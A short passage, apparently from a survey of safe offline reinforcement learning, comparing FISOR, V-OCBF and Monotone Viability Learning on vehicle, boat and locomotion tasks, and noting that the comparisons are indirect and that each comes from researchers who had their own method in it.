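FISOR is the only method that appears in nearly all of these comparisons, so it links them indirectly. It was safer than the conservative barrier on the vehicle, and on Swimmer and Hopper it had a lower cost than the average filtered controller. V-OCBF did better than FISOR on the vehicle and the boat, and Monotone Viability Learning, tested on its own car task, recovered a more accurate safe set than FISOR did. FISOR's performance varied too much from task to task for these results to rank V-OCBF against Monotone Viability Learning.

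Every comparison described here also comes from researchers who had their own method in it. This includes the DSRL results, because several DSRL researchers also developed CDT, the method with the best balance of reward and cost.
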